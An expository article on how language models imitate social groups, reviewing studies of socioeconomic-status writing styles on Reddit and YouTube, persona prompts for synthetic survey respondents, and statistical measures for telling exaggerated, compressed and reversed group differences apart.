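# How language models imitate social groups: exaggerated, missed and real differences between communities

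## What it means for a language model to imitate a social group

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People often ask these models to write as a particular kind of person, for example by finishing someone's social media post, playing a character, or answering an opinion survey as a woman, a pensioner or a high earner would. The resulting text portrays a group, and researchers in linguistics, computer science and the social sciences now compare that portrayal with how the group's members write and answer themselves.

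In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models Reddit posts cut off after 25 words, using three different prompts. The first prompt asks only for a completion. The second asks for a completion "using the same style, tone, and diction of the first part". The third keeps that request and adds the writer's social status. For example, it describes a post from r/povertyfinance, a forum for people short of money, as "written by a user from a lower socioeconomic status". For a post from r/sailing, it replaces "lower" with "upper".

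The author stays the same from prompt to prompt, so the ideal completion is always what that person went on to write. Naming the author's class helps only when 25 words leave the model unsure who is writing. Completions for the two forums should differ only as much as the real posts do, which may not be much. Bassignana and colleagues compared posts on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade a reader needs to follow a text. Posts averaged 7.04 on the lower-status forums and 7.18 on the upper-status ones. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a school year.

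"Class" here means socioeconomic status (SES), a person's standing by income, education and occupation. The researchers inferred it from the forums people used, without asking what they earned. They took forums about poverty and frugal living as signs of low SES, and forums about golf, opera and yachting as signs of high SES. This method can misclassify people, since some who post about tennis, for example, are poor.

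### From continuing a text to following an instruction

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to give the highest possible probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens before it. They call this stage pre-training, and *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "base" model for one that has had no other training. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates, a base model treats an instruction like any other text to complete, so "Complete the following Reddit post" might lead to a second instruction instead of a post.

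Instruction tuning changes this by applying the same next-token objective to examples that pair an instruction with a good response, until the model responds to instructions instead of continuing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the step as standard practice. The developer usually then trains the model on a preferred and a rejected response to each instruction, so that it learns to make the preferred one more probable. Most models that people use to imitate groups have been through all these stages, so they have learned both to predict how different kinds of writers continue a text and to produce responses that human judges like. These aims can conflict when the model imitates a writer who is careless, rude or hard to follow.

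Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described one way to think about the result in its 2026 *persona selection model*. In this account, pre-training produces a predictor that can simulate many characters from its training text, real and fictional, and later training refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". The model is therefore doing the same sort of thing when it finishes a post in the voice of a struggling tenant as when it answers a question as the Assistant. Anthropic presents the account as a useful mental model, and it does not settle how good any given simulation is.

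### Labels, hints, styles and personas

A cue is anything in a prompt that points to a social group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) separate explicit cues, which state an identity, from implicit ones, which only suggest it. Group labels are explicit cues, including the phrase about lower socioeconomic status and "User is a Black male", which Tonneau and colleagues placed in a short memory note before a medical question. To make the cue implicit, they changed the note to "User name is Tyrone", or dropped it and wrote the question in African American Vernacular English, so that it began "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". They also used an earlier conversation with a user from the group, in one case about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. *One Persona,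 Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also varies where explicit cues appear, putting them either in the user's own message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

A style instruction, such as the request for "the same style, tone, and diction", refers only to the text and names no group. But the text itself may be an implicit cue, since a reader can infer a good deal about the writer's circumstances from 25 words about an eviction notice. Even the plainest of the three Reddit prompts may therefore contain a cue, though it has no label. Comparing the second and third prompts isolates the effect of adding the label.

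A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, for example "You are a Hispanic woman". In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts from 47 papers and found that they differed in how they assigned the role and how they indicated the group. Some assigned the role directly, some asked the model to "think of" such a person, and some set up an interview in which the interviewee had already stated a gender or race and the model had to continue. Some named the group in an ordinary phrase or a form-like entry ("a person of gender 'female'"), while others only implied it through a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez".

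It also matters whether the cue describes the person the model writes as or the person it writes to. A user asking about unexplained weight loss needs the same advice about seeing a doctor, whatever their race. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions that should get the same answer for every group, and they count any difference between groups as bias. In a simulated survey, where the model writes as a member of a group, its answers should differ between groups as much as real people's opinions do. In a single study, Lutz and colleagues expect group differences in survey answers but argue that a model should not make self-descriptions differ by race or gender alone, since there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions do.

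### How communities differ in the way they write and speak

Researchers have long tested the claim that social groups differ in style, meaning how they say things rather than what they talk about. In November 1962, the linguist William Labov visited three Manhattan department stores and asked staff for a department he knew was on the fourth floor. He was listening for the "r" in "fourth floor", which many New Yorkers dropped but which had come to carry prestige. He then pretended not to have heard, so that they would repeat the words with more emphasis. *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores* (Labov, 1972) covers 264 employees. At expensive Saks, 62 percent pronounced at least some of the r's, compared with 51 percent at mid-priced Macy's and 20 percent at the cheap store, S. Klein.

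The stores rank as a theory of class and speech predicts, but the overlap between them is just as important for imitating a class. More than a third of the Saks staff pronounced no r at all, and one in five at S. Klein pronounced some, so hearing one employee say "fourth floor" would have been poor evidence of where they worked. Individuals also shifted with the situation. At S. Klein, r-pronunciation rose from 5 to 18 percent as the context became more emphatic. Labov took his notes from memory and knew what he was hoping to find, which he acknowledged could have biased the results. But the ranking held, with somewhat smaller differences, when he counted only white saleswomen native to New York, and Guy (2018), in *Saks vs. Macys*, found Saks still ahead of Macy's when he repeated the study at the two surviving stores. By then the share of staff who pronounced every r had grown 2.8-fold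 at both, so an accurate imitation of a Macy's employee from 1962 would be inaccurate for one today.

*Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (Tran and Ostendorf, 2016) compared how well style and topic identify an online community. It trained programs to tell which of eight Reddit communities a discussion came from, with a ninth class for everything else. Some programs used topics, meaning sets of words that tend to occur together. Another used style: it kept 854 words, most of them common, and replaced every other word with its part of speech, so that a rare noun became "noun". The style program classified 86.5 percent of discussions correctly and the topic programs about 70 percent, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. On the collected comments of a single author, which cover many subjects, the style program was right 51 percent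 of the time and the topic programs about 28 percent. Discussions closer to a community's style also tended to receive more approving votes from its members, but discussions closer to its usual topics did not.

That program's measure of "style" also captured subject matter. Its 854 words included "reps" and "cardio" from the fitness forum and "particle" from the science one, and a version restricted to parts of speech managed only 27.6 percent. Cork, Everson and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Collective self-understanding*. They took almost 1.8 million comments from 15 forums and kept only 41 features that reveal little about subject matter, such as the rates of pronouns and articles. Their programs could still tell the forums apart. Even r/homeless and the forum closest to it in style, r/sales, differed enough for a program to sort a pair of comments, one from each, correctly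 about 74 times in 100. Few outsiders would have guessed that r/sales was the closest, and in the older research that guided the choice of forums, people had grouped the homeless with other stigmatised groups.

Even when communities write differently on average, the members of each still vary. Mankarious, Zeid and colleagues (2026), in *Mirroring Minds*, compared 7,758 people who reported an ADHD diagnosis and wrote in r/ADHD with 5,706 who reported an autism diagnosis and wrote in r/autism. The widest gap among 115 word categories was in words about time, which made up 5.6 percent of the average ADHD poster's text and 3.9 percent of the average autistic poster's, a difference of 0.76 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random member of the ADHD group uses more time words than a random member of the autism group about seven times in ten. Part of the gap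 may reflect subject matter, and part depends on the audience. Posters with ADHD used markedly fewer time words in r/autism than their group did in r/ADHD, while autistic posters used more in r/ADHD than their group did in r/autism.

Work on income and gender also suggests real but loose patterns. Flekova, Ungar and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2016), in *Exploring Stylistic Variation with Age and Income on Twitter*, estimated the incomes of 5,191 users from their occupations and found that richer users wrote text that was harder to read and had fewer pronouns. No single feature correlated with income above 0.35, and a correlation of 0.3 leaves about nine tenths of the variation in income unexplained. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, grouped 14,000 Twitter users by their language. Some clusters were made up largely of one gender but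 used language in ways that went against that gender's average. Users who wrote unlike their own gender also tended to have fewer connections within it. A model that gave every woman the average woman's style would misrepresent the women who write differently.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning distinguish two kinds of harm a system can do to a group. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly denies members of a group a good such as a job, a loan or a home. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group wrongly or demeaningly. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the distinction to Barocas and colleagues (2017) and illustrates the second kind with search engines, which returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". These results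 didn't directly deny anyone a job or a loan, but they could affect what people believe about women and Black girls, and therefore the standing of both groups in society.

Imitation mostly raises the second concern, representational harm. A model that gives every poor Reddit user clumsy grammar does not directly deprive anyone of anything, whereas a salary adviser that suggests lower figures to users with certain first names does. The two harms are connected, since an employer who absorbs a demeaning picture of a group may later act on it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats representational harm as contributing to allocational harm in many cases, and also as damaging in its own right. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system does with words from the effect those words have in the world,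 and locates the harm in the effect. Counting pronouns or syllables can show that a model's picture of a group is distorted, but further evidence is needed to show that the distortion hurts anyone.

### Five possible outcomes

For any one feature, the gap between two groups in a model's output can relate to the gap between the real groups in five ways. The human figure below is the Reddit difference in Flesch-Kincaid grade, upper minus lower SES. The model figures are invented for illustration.

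| Outcome | Human gap | Model gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | +0.14 | +0.15 | Same direction, about the same size |
| Exaggerated | +0.14 | +1.50 | Same direction, larger |
| Compressed | +0.14 | +0.02 | Smaller, or missing altogether |
| Reversed | +0.14 | −0.50 | Opposite direction |
| Invented | None | +1.00 | A difference where the real groups have none |

One model can produce several of these at once. For example, it may exaggerate the difference in word length between two communities while reversing the difference in post length. A matched gap does not guarantee a good imitation, because both sets of completions may be two grades too hard and still differ by 0.14.

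Invention is the hardest of the five to establish because it requires knowing that a human difference is absent. Bassignana and colleagues also collected captions from YouTube videos by the two groups. The average Flesch-Kincaid scores were 4.61 for lower SES and 4.21 for upper SES. This gap is wider than the one on Reddit and in the opposite direction, but chance could explain it in a set of 1,094 videos. If a model wrote harder captions for the upper group, a critic could cite this evidence to call the difference invented, but a larger sample might show that the model had reversed a real difference.

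## How to tell exaggerated differences from real ones

A claim that a model makes two groups "more distinct" than they are can mean that the model moves their averages further apart or that it reduces the overlap between their members. A model can bring the averages closer together and still reduce the overlap, so the same outputs can support opposite conclusions.

Two recent studies of synthetic respondents, language models that answer surveys in place of people, seem to disagree. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models treat group membership as far more decisive than it is. *Necessary for What?* (Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that models make groups look too much alike. The studies used different models, questions and prompts, which may explain much of the conflict, but they also measured different things.

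### Five measures

The simplest measure is the between-group gap, the average for group A minus the average for group B. Dividing the model's gap by the human gap gives a ratio:

gap ratio = (model average A − model average B) / (human average A − human average B)

A ratio of 1 means the model's difference between the groups matches the real one. A ratio above 1 means the model exaggerates the difference, a ratio between 0 and 1 means it shrinks it, and a negative ratio means it reverses it. For multiple-choice questions, the calculation uses the share of each group that chose a given answer instead of the group's average.

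The ratio of the model's gap to the human gap becomes unstable as the human gap nears zero. On a question about whether government should provide for people, Chen and colleagues found that answers differed between education levels by under 5 percentage points among humans and by 74 in a model, a ratio of 16. If the human gap had been 1 point and the model's gap the same, the ratio would have been 74. When the human gap is this small, the two gaps are more informative than the ratio.

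Cohen's d, the standardised gap, divides the gap by how much individuals vary:

d = gap / s

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, roughly how far a typical member is from the group's average. Posters with ADHD and autistic posters differ by 0.76 standard deviations in time words, so d is 0.76.

Eta-squared (η²) is the share of all the variation that lies between groups:

η² = B / (B + W)

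The share of variation in answers that group membership explains is η² = B / (B + W). B is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the group averages around the overall average, and W is the average variance of members around their own group's average. When η² is 0, the groups have the same average, and when it is 1, a person's group fully determines their answer. Chen and colleagues subtract the human η² from the model's to get a stereotyping index. A positive index indicates over-determination, meaning that group membership explains a larger share of the variation in the model's answers than in people's.

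Averages mean nothing for answers without a natural order, such as a choice of political party. Cramér's V works instead from a table that counts how many members of each group gave each answer:

V = √(χ² / (N × (m − 1))), where χ² is the sum of (O − E)² / E over all cells

O is the count in a cell, and E is the count expected there if every group answered in the same proportions. N is the number of people, and m is the smaller of the number of groups and the number of possible answers. V also runs from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues used V to check whether over-determination depended on the numbers they had assigned to the answers, and found it did not.

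The fifth measure is the accuracy of a classifier, a program that guesses the group from an output. The researcher trains it on some outputs and counts its correct guesses on others, as Tran and Ostendorf did with Reddit communities. If a single score follows bell curves of the same width in two equal-sized groups, the best rule is to split at the midpoint between the averages, and accuracy depends only on d:

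accuracy = Φ(|d| / 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no gap, accuracy is Φ(0), or 50 percent.

### Compressed and more distinct at once

Suppose two equal-sized groups answer a long questionnaire, and each person's score is the average of their answers, from 1 to 5. The first group averages 3.2 and the second 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each. A model imitates both groups and produces averages of 3.1 and 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. In the table, all four sets of scores are assumed to follow bell curves.

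| Measure | Humans | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group gap | 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4 | 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2 |
| Cohen's d | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.0 |
| η² | 0.04 / (0.04 + 1.00) ≈ 0.04 | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.50 |
| Correct guesses, splitting at 3.0 | Φ(0.2) ≈ 58% | Φ(1.0) ≈ 84% |
| Cramér's V, above or below 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

The overall average is 3.0 for both the people and the model. Each human group's average is 0.2 away from it, so the variance between groups (B) is 0.2², or 0.04, while the variance within groups (W) is 1.0², or 1. Each of the model's group averages is 0.1 away, so B is 0.01, and W is also 0.01. Half of the variation in the model's scores is therefore between groups, compared with about 4 percent among people.

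The gap ratio is 0.5, so the model has compressed the difference between the groups to half its real size. It has also flattened the groups, cutting the spread within each to a tenth. Because the spread shrank more than the gap, the standardised gap is five times its real size. A random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second 92 percent of the time in the model, compared with 61 percent in reality. Reading individual answers would therefore lead someone to overestimate how far apart the groups are, even though the model's gap underestimates it.

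Real models often understate the spread of human answers, though less drastically. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared model predictions with human answers in four datasets. The median ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one was 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.99. These ratios pool all respondents to a question. If the spread within each group shrank by the same factor, a model that matched the human gap between groups exactly would still produce a d about 1.6 to 2 times the human value in three of the four datasets.

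Chen and colleagues present over-determination as the opposite of flattening, by which they mean the loss of differences between groups. If flattening instead means too little spread within a group, it is one cause of a high η². Because η² alone can't show whether a model moved the groups apart or made the members of each group more alike, a study also needs to report the gap between groups and the spread within them.

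When a study compares groups by counting the answers on one side of a cut-off, as both survey studies do, the choice of cut-off can determine whether the model appears to exaggerate a difference or miss it. In the example, 58 percent of the first human group and 42 percent of the second score above 3.0, a gap of 16 points. The model's gap at that cut-off is 68 points, about four times as large. At a cut-off of 3.5, the human gap is 14 points and the model's is practically zero, because almost none of its scores are that high.

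### Why direction comes before size

If the model in the example had swapped its averages, giving the first group 2.9 and the second 3.1, it would have reversed the difference between the groups. η², V, classifier accuracy and the size of d would all stay the same. Only the signed measures would change, with the gap ratio going from 0.5 to −0.5. A researcher who used only unsigned measures could therefore mistake a reversal for an exaggeration.

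Averaging over many comparisons can hide reversed differences. Suppose a model reproduces half of the human differences and reverses the other half, all at full size. Its average gap ratio (the model's difference divided by the human difference) is 0, the same as if it showed no differences between groups. If the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, the result is 1, the same as for a perfect match.

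Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku sort the differences before discussing their size. A human difference counts as reproduced if the model shows a gap of at least 5 percentage points in the same direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero. It counts as reversed if the model shows such a gap in the opposite direction, and as missed otherwise. Some differences count as missed because the estimate is too uncertain, so the researchers conclude that a model shows practically no difference only when the 90 percent interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Applying the same test to the human answers would help identify differences that the model invented.

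With more than two groups, getting the direction right means putting the groups in the right order. Chen and colleagues checked whether a model and a survey agreed on which group was the most extreme. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for one answer per respondent, it picked a different group from the survey in half of the comparisons from a US survey and 72 percent of those from an international one. Some of these errors matter little, because the top two groups may be almost tied. The researchers therefore also calculate how much less common the attitude is in the group the model picked than in the group that ranks first in the survey.

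### Choices that tilt the result

Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku tested only differences of at least 5 points among the human respondents, again with an interval that excludes zero. This left 1,281 comparisons from a Pew Research Center panel and 1,268 from the International Social Survey Programme. The rule suits their purpose of checking whether a synthetic survey would support the same conclusions as the real one. But it can't reveal invented differences, because it removes every pair of groups whose survey answers were similar. It also leaves out many comparisons that involve small groups, as the researchers acknowledge.

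The same rule also lowers the gap ratio. If two groups truly differ by 5 points, one survey might find a gap of 2 by chance and another a gap of 8. Only the second could pass, and a model that gave the true gap of 5 would then have a ratio of 0.63 and appear to have understated the difference. Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku used a regression fitted to other respondents' answers, which provides a useful check. Its median ratio was 0.74 in one survey and 0.55 in the other, while the median model's was 0.21 in both. Selection may partly explain why even the regression fell short of 1, but it is unlikely to explain why the models' ratios were so much lower.

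Chen and colleagues looked directly for differences that models invent. They counted the cases where human groups differed by at most 10 points but the model's simulated groups differed by at least 25. These made up to 41 percent of the international comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these differences are probably exaggerated rather than invented, since a human gap of 9 points may be real.

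The way a researcher collects answers can also exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent for every persona in one group and 40 percent for every persona in another. Recording the probabilities produces a gap of 20 points. Recording only the likeliest answer for each persona produces a gap of 100 points, because everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no. Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities produces a gap of about 20 points again.

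Random drawing doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model asked for one answer may favour the typical one. Chen and colleagues drew answers at random under two prompts, one asking for a single answer and one for a probability for each option. They measured the distance between the model's overall answer shares and people's, where 0 means identical. On the US questions, the distance was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. But asking for probabilities did not eliminate over-determination, which was slightly higher with probabilities than with single answers for both Claude models on the US questions.

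A widely read study by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some responses as nearly universal. Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku point out that Pew drew one answer per respondent, which can make a common attitude look near-unanimous. The method may therefore have contributed to the exaggeration, but finding out how much would require rerunning the study with full answer distributions.

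Full distributions can also mislead if the researcher reduces each one to its average. Suppose a model's possible answers for any one persona have a variance of 0.99, and the averages of different personas in a group have a variance of 0.01. The total variance is 1.00, the same as in the human groups of the worked example. Dividing the model's gap of 0.2 by the full standard deviation of 1.0 gives a d of 0.2. If the researcher compares only the personas' averages, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and d rises to 2.0.

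Testing many features at once produces false alarms. Comparing two identical groups on 115 word categories, the number Mankarious and colleagues used, would produce about six "significant" differences at the usual 5 percent threshold. Chen and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a study reports, and it barely changed their counts. Such corrections don't help if a researcher looks through many features and reports the one with the widest model gap. Choosing a feature this way tends to make exaggeration look worse than it is.

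A classifier can be highly accurate on a model's output even if the groups differ only modestly on every trait, because it adds up small gaps. It would be right 54 percent of the time with one feature whose d is 0.2, and about 74 percent of the time with 40 unrelated features of that size. A classifier may also be picking up something trivial, such as a persona that keeps mentioning its own group.

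Some measures, such as CoMPosT, a caricature score for simulated speakers, use no human sample and compare a model's outputs only with its other outputs. They can show that a label changes the text a great deal, but whether the change is too great depends on how much the real groups differ. A gap of one school grade between completions for r/sailing and r/povertyfinance would be an exaggeration only because the real posts differ by much less. Tonneau and colleagues needed no human sample for their medical questions because any gap was too large, but imitation rarely has a correct gap that is fixed in advance.

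### The human reference

The human sample should come from the communities the model is imitating and be the same kind of writing as the model's output. The reading-level gap that Bassignana and colleagues measured reversed between Reddit posts and YouTube captions, so a model could match the direction of the gap in one and not the other. The sample should also come from the period being imitated, because a community's speech can change, as it has in New York department stores since 1962.

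The human and model samples should also be similar in size, because η² can't go below zero, so chance inflates it, especially in small samples. If n people fall into k groups that don't differ, η² will still average (k − 1) / (n − 1). Chen and colleagues used about 100 respondents per question for the models but calculated the human figures from the full surveys. With seven political categories, chance would produce an η² of about 0.06 for 100 respondents and close to zero for several thousand.

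On the US questions, the median stereotyping index ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 across models and prompts, so the difference in sample size could account for part of the index, but it can't account for the largest cases. For example, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers.

### The baseline

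A human reference shows how far a model's predictions are from the truth, but not whether distinguishing between the groups made them more accurate. Testing that requires a baseline that ignores group differences, such as predicting the overall average for every group. In the worked example, this baseline predicts 3.0 for both groups and misses each by 0.2. The model predicts 3.1 and 2.9, missing each by 0.1, so it is more accurate than the baseline even though it compresses the gap. If it had predicted 3.5 and 2.5, it would have missed each by 0.3 and been less accurate. When the model has the overall level right, it is more accurate than the baseline only if its gap ratio is between 0 and 2, meaning that it neither reverses the real gap nor more than doubles it.

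Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, ran this comparison with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer. Exaggeration could produce this result, but so could an error in the overall level. A model that gave the two groups in the example 3.6 and 3.2 would reproduce the gap perfectly but still be less accurate than the survey average, because it would miss each group's average by 0.4. The comparison can therefore show that the group answers are unhelpful, but the researcher has to look at the gaps to find out why. Ratto found that the models compressed the gaps on some topics and exaggerated them on others.

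Baselines matter just as much when a study predicts individuals. If most people answer a question in similar ways, predicting the average answer for everyone produces small errors, and a model can score well by doing little more than that. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that used simulated people. Six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, but none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues tested, the average answer was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The models did use the personas a little. In one dataset, the models' predictions explained 4.4 percent of how people deviated from the average, and this fell to almost nothing when the researchers assigned the predictions to the wrong people.

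Another baseline is the same model run without any personal details, which shows how much the details add. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that simulations of specific people were only modestly more accurate than this baseline. Chen and colleagues instead compared models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. This tests whether a model makes good use of the group information it receives. The best model only tied with the table on the US questions, and every model was at least 11 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international ones.

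The lookup table and the overall average have an advantage over a model because they use human answers to the question being tested, which people who turn to a model often lack. A model that does worse than them may still be useful for a new question. But researchers can run the test on questions that people have already answered, and if a model's group answers are less accurate than the average on those, there is little reason to trust the gaps it produces elsewhere. Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku recommend auditing models on old questions in this way, and warn that models may rely on the group label even more on new ones.

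## Asking for a style and naming a social class

The Reddit experiment uses three prompts on the same openings to show what a style instruction adds to a plain request for a completion, and what naming a social class adds to both. Bassignana and colleagues presented it in March 2026 at VarDial, a workshop on closely related languages, varieties and dialects. The style instruction changed very little, but naming a class made the completions for the two classes differ, often more than the classes' real writing does and sometimes in the wrong direction.

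### How the researchers sorted writers by class

The human material consists of 3,677 Reddit posts and transcribed speech from 1,094 YouTube videos. Of the posts, 1,988 come from ten forums about poverty or thrift, such as r/poor, r/Frugal and r/Cheap_Meals. The other 1,689 come from 23 forums that represent the upper group. A few are about wealth, including r/fatFIRE, where people plan a comfortable early retirement. Most are about pastimes that earlier research had linked to the upper class, such as rowing, polo, opera and fencing. Bassignana and colleagues relied on hobbies because rich people seldom discuss their wealth, and forums such as r/Rich mainly attract people who want to become rich.

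To exclude casual visitors, they kept only users who had posted or commented at least ten times across a group's forums, and in at least three of them. They took at most one post per user and dropped posts with links or fewer than 50 words. A well-paid bargain hunter could still pass these filters, and so could a poor regular of r/Hunting, r/Shooting and r/CompetitionShooting.

For YouTube, the researchers searched for vlogs, in which people film their own lives. Their search phrases for the lower group included "food bank haul" and "living paycheck to paycheck", and those for the upper group included "yacht" and "classical music". They kept only videos with a first-person pronoun in the title, leaving 472 for the lower group and 622 for the upper.

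They then checked the sorting with Flesch-Kincaid and six other readability formulas. Flekova and colleagues had found that Twitter users with higher incomes wrote harder text. If that also holds on Reddit, posts from upper-status forums should be harder to read. They scored as harder on all seven formulas, and six of the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formulas mostly measure the same things, the lengths of words and sentences, and the differences are small. The Coleman-Liau scores, for example, were 6.43 for the upper-status forums and 6.16 for the others.

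The same check did not support the division into groups on YouTube. Six formulas showed no reliable difference between the groups, and on the seventh, Flesch Reading Ease, the upper group's captions scored as slightly easier (85.71 against 85.01, where higher is easier). Bassignana and colleagues point out that the formulas suit written language better than speech. That is a fair reason to discount the result, but the YouTube groups still lack outside confirmation.

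### Four models and 94 features

Bassignana and colleagues took their design from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), which gave models about 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same "style, tone, and diction". Bassignana and colleagues gave models only the first 25 words. That is roughly a sixth of an average Reddit post in the data, which has about 150 tokens, and little more than 1 percent of an average caption, which has about 2,000.

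The four models were Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral AI's Mistral Small 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and OpenAI's GPT-5. All were instruction-tuned models from 2025. Each model wrote one completion for each combination of text and prompt, which made about 44,000 completions for Reddit alone.

Of the 94 features, 67 come from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, who compares the grammar of different kinds of text, such as conversation and academic prose. The list includes pronouns, tenses, contractions and constructions such as the stranded preposition in "the shop I was thinking of". The other 27 are rates of parts of speech, measures of length, and a few measures of style, such as how concrete the vocabulary is and how many words occur only once in a text.

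On Reddit, the two human groups differed reliably on 31 of the 94 features, after a strict correction for testing so many at once. The main comparison between models and people uses only those 31, so it can show where models exaggerate, compress or reverse a difference between the human groups. It would miss any difference the models invented, because that would be among the other 63 features. The researchers plot each feature's rate relative to its rate in the human lower-status posts, so a value of 2 means the feature is twice as common as in those posts.

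### The style instruction

Asking for the same style, tone and diction made little difference. The completions looked much the same as those from the plain prompt.

The results by feature mostly count against one possible explanation, that the instruction is redundant because a model already matches a writer's style when it continues a text. With either prompt, the models got the direction of the difference right for several parts of speech. They used more pronouns and verbs when continuing lower-status posts, and more determiners (words such as "the" and "a") when continuing upper-status ones. But their words were about equally long for both groups, they barely varied their use of nouns, and they missed the difference in words used only once.

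The instruction to match style did not correct even the most visible mismatch, length. With all three prompts, completions by Gemma and GPT-5 were about twice as long as the real text. Matching style may not imply matching length, but someone who wanted a Reddit post to read like its author's would notice the difference.

Reinhart and colleagues found that models also keep a style of their own after an opening twenty times as long. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "raising her glass, she thanked the crew", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations, nouns such as "development" that come from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often as people. Versions of Meta's Llama 3 without instruction tuning stayed close to human rates, while the tuned versions did not. Every prompt in the study asked for the same style, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the request. They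 do show that a model given both a long sample and a style instruction can still write unlike the sample.

### The group label

The groups differed more clearly when the prompt also named the writer's class. The table lists the main features that Bassignana and colleagues discuss for Reddit.

| Feature | Human difference | Models without the label | Models with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Longer in upper group | About the same for both groups | Exaggerated by all four |
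| Determiners | More in upper group | Right direction | Wider gap |
| Pronouns, verbs, some adverbs | More in lower group | Right direction | Wider gap |
| Concreteness | More concrete in lower group | Right direction but weak | Wider gap |
| Nouns | Groups differ | Little difference | Reversed by Mistral and Qwen |
| Words used only once | More in lower group | Little difference | Reversed by Mistral and Qwen |
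| Text length | Longer in lower group | Reversed by Mistral and Qwen | Reversal grows in both |

Word length is the clearest case of exaggeration. With the label, all four models gave the lower group shorter words and the upper group longer words than their members really use. The label was the only change to the prompt, and word lengths for the two groups moved in opposite directions from almost the same starting point. A general tendency, such as using long words, would have shifted both groups the same way.

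The evidence is less exact for determiners and pronouns. Bassignana and colleagues report that the label widened these gaps, and they judge that the differences with the label are often larger than the human ones. They base this on plotted rates and tested significance only for the differences between the human groups, so chance could explain some of the extra difference for a single model and feature. Chance is unlikely to explain the word length result, because four models from four companies agree and each average comes from well over a thousand completions.

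Real posts average about 159 tokens in the lower group and about 135 in the upper group. The researchers suggest that upper-status writers have a wider vocabulary and need fewer words. Only Mistral and Qwen reversed this pattern, writing more for the upper group and less for the lower, and the class label strengthened the reversal. A researcher who checked only whether the label made these models' outputs more distinct would have counted the stronger reversal as a success.

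Length also complicates the vocabulary results. Liimatta (2020), in *Using lengthwise scaling to compare feature frequencies across text lengths on Reddit*, warns that texts of different lengths are hard to compare, especially when many are very short. Longer texts repeat more words. All four models had a lower type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) than people did, which Bassignana and colleagues read as repetitiveness. For Gemma and GPT-5, part of this difference could come from writing twice as much, unless the calculation corrects for length.

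The reversal in words used only once is harder to interpret. Among people, the lower group's posts are longer and have more such words. In Mistral's and Qwen's labelled completions, they are shorter and have fewer. A raw count of these words would produce both patterns, because it grows with text length. But Bassignana and colleagues describe the feature as a ratio, which should fall as a text gets longer. If it is a ratio, the reversal is real, and the difference in length makes it look smaller than it is. Recomputing the feature on texts cut to equal length would show whether the reversal is real. Until then, the reversals in nouns and text length are the safer examples.

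### Captions from YouTube

Another 26 features separated the human groups in YouTube speech but not on Reddit. The researchers compared these features under the plain prompt and the prompt with the label.

All four models correctly used fewer indefinite pronouns, such as "anybody" and "something", for the upper group, though not in the human proportions. Upper-status speakers also used more participles after nouns, as in "the storm causing the delay", and the models generally did too, except for Mistral and GPT-5 when the prompt included the label. The models used too few demonstrative pronouns ("this is great") and did not vary them by class. For contractions and stranded prepositions, two of the clearest signs of informal speech, the models' trends were the opposite of the human ones.

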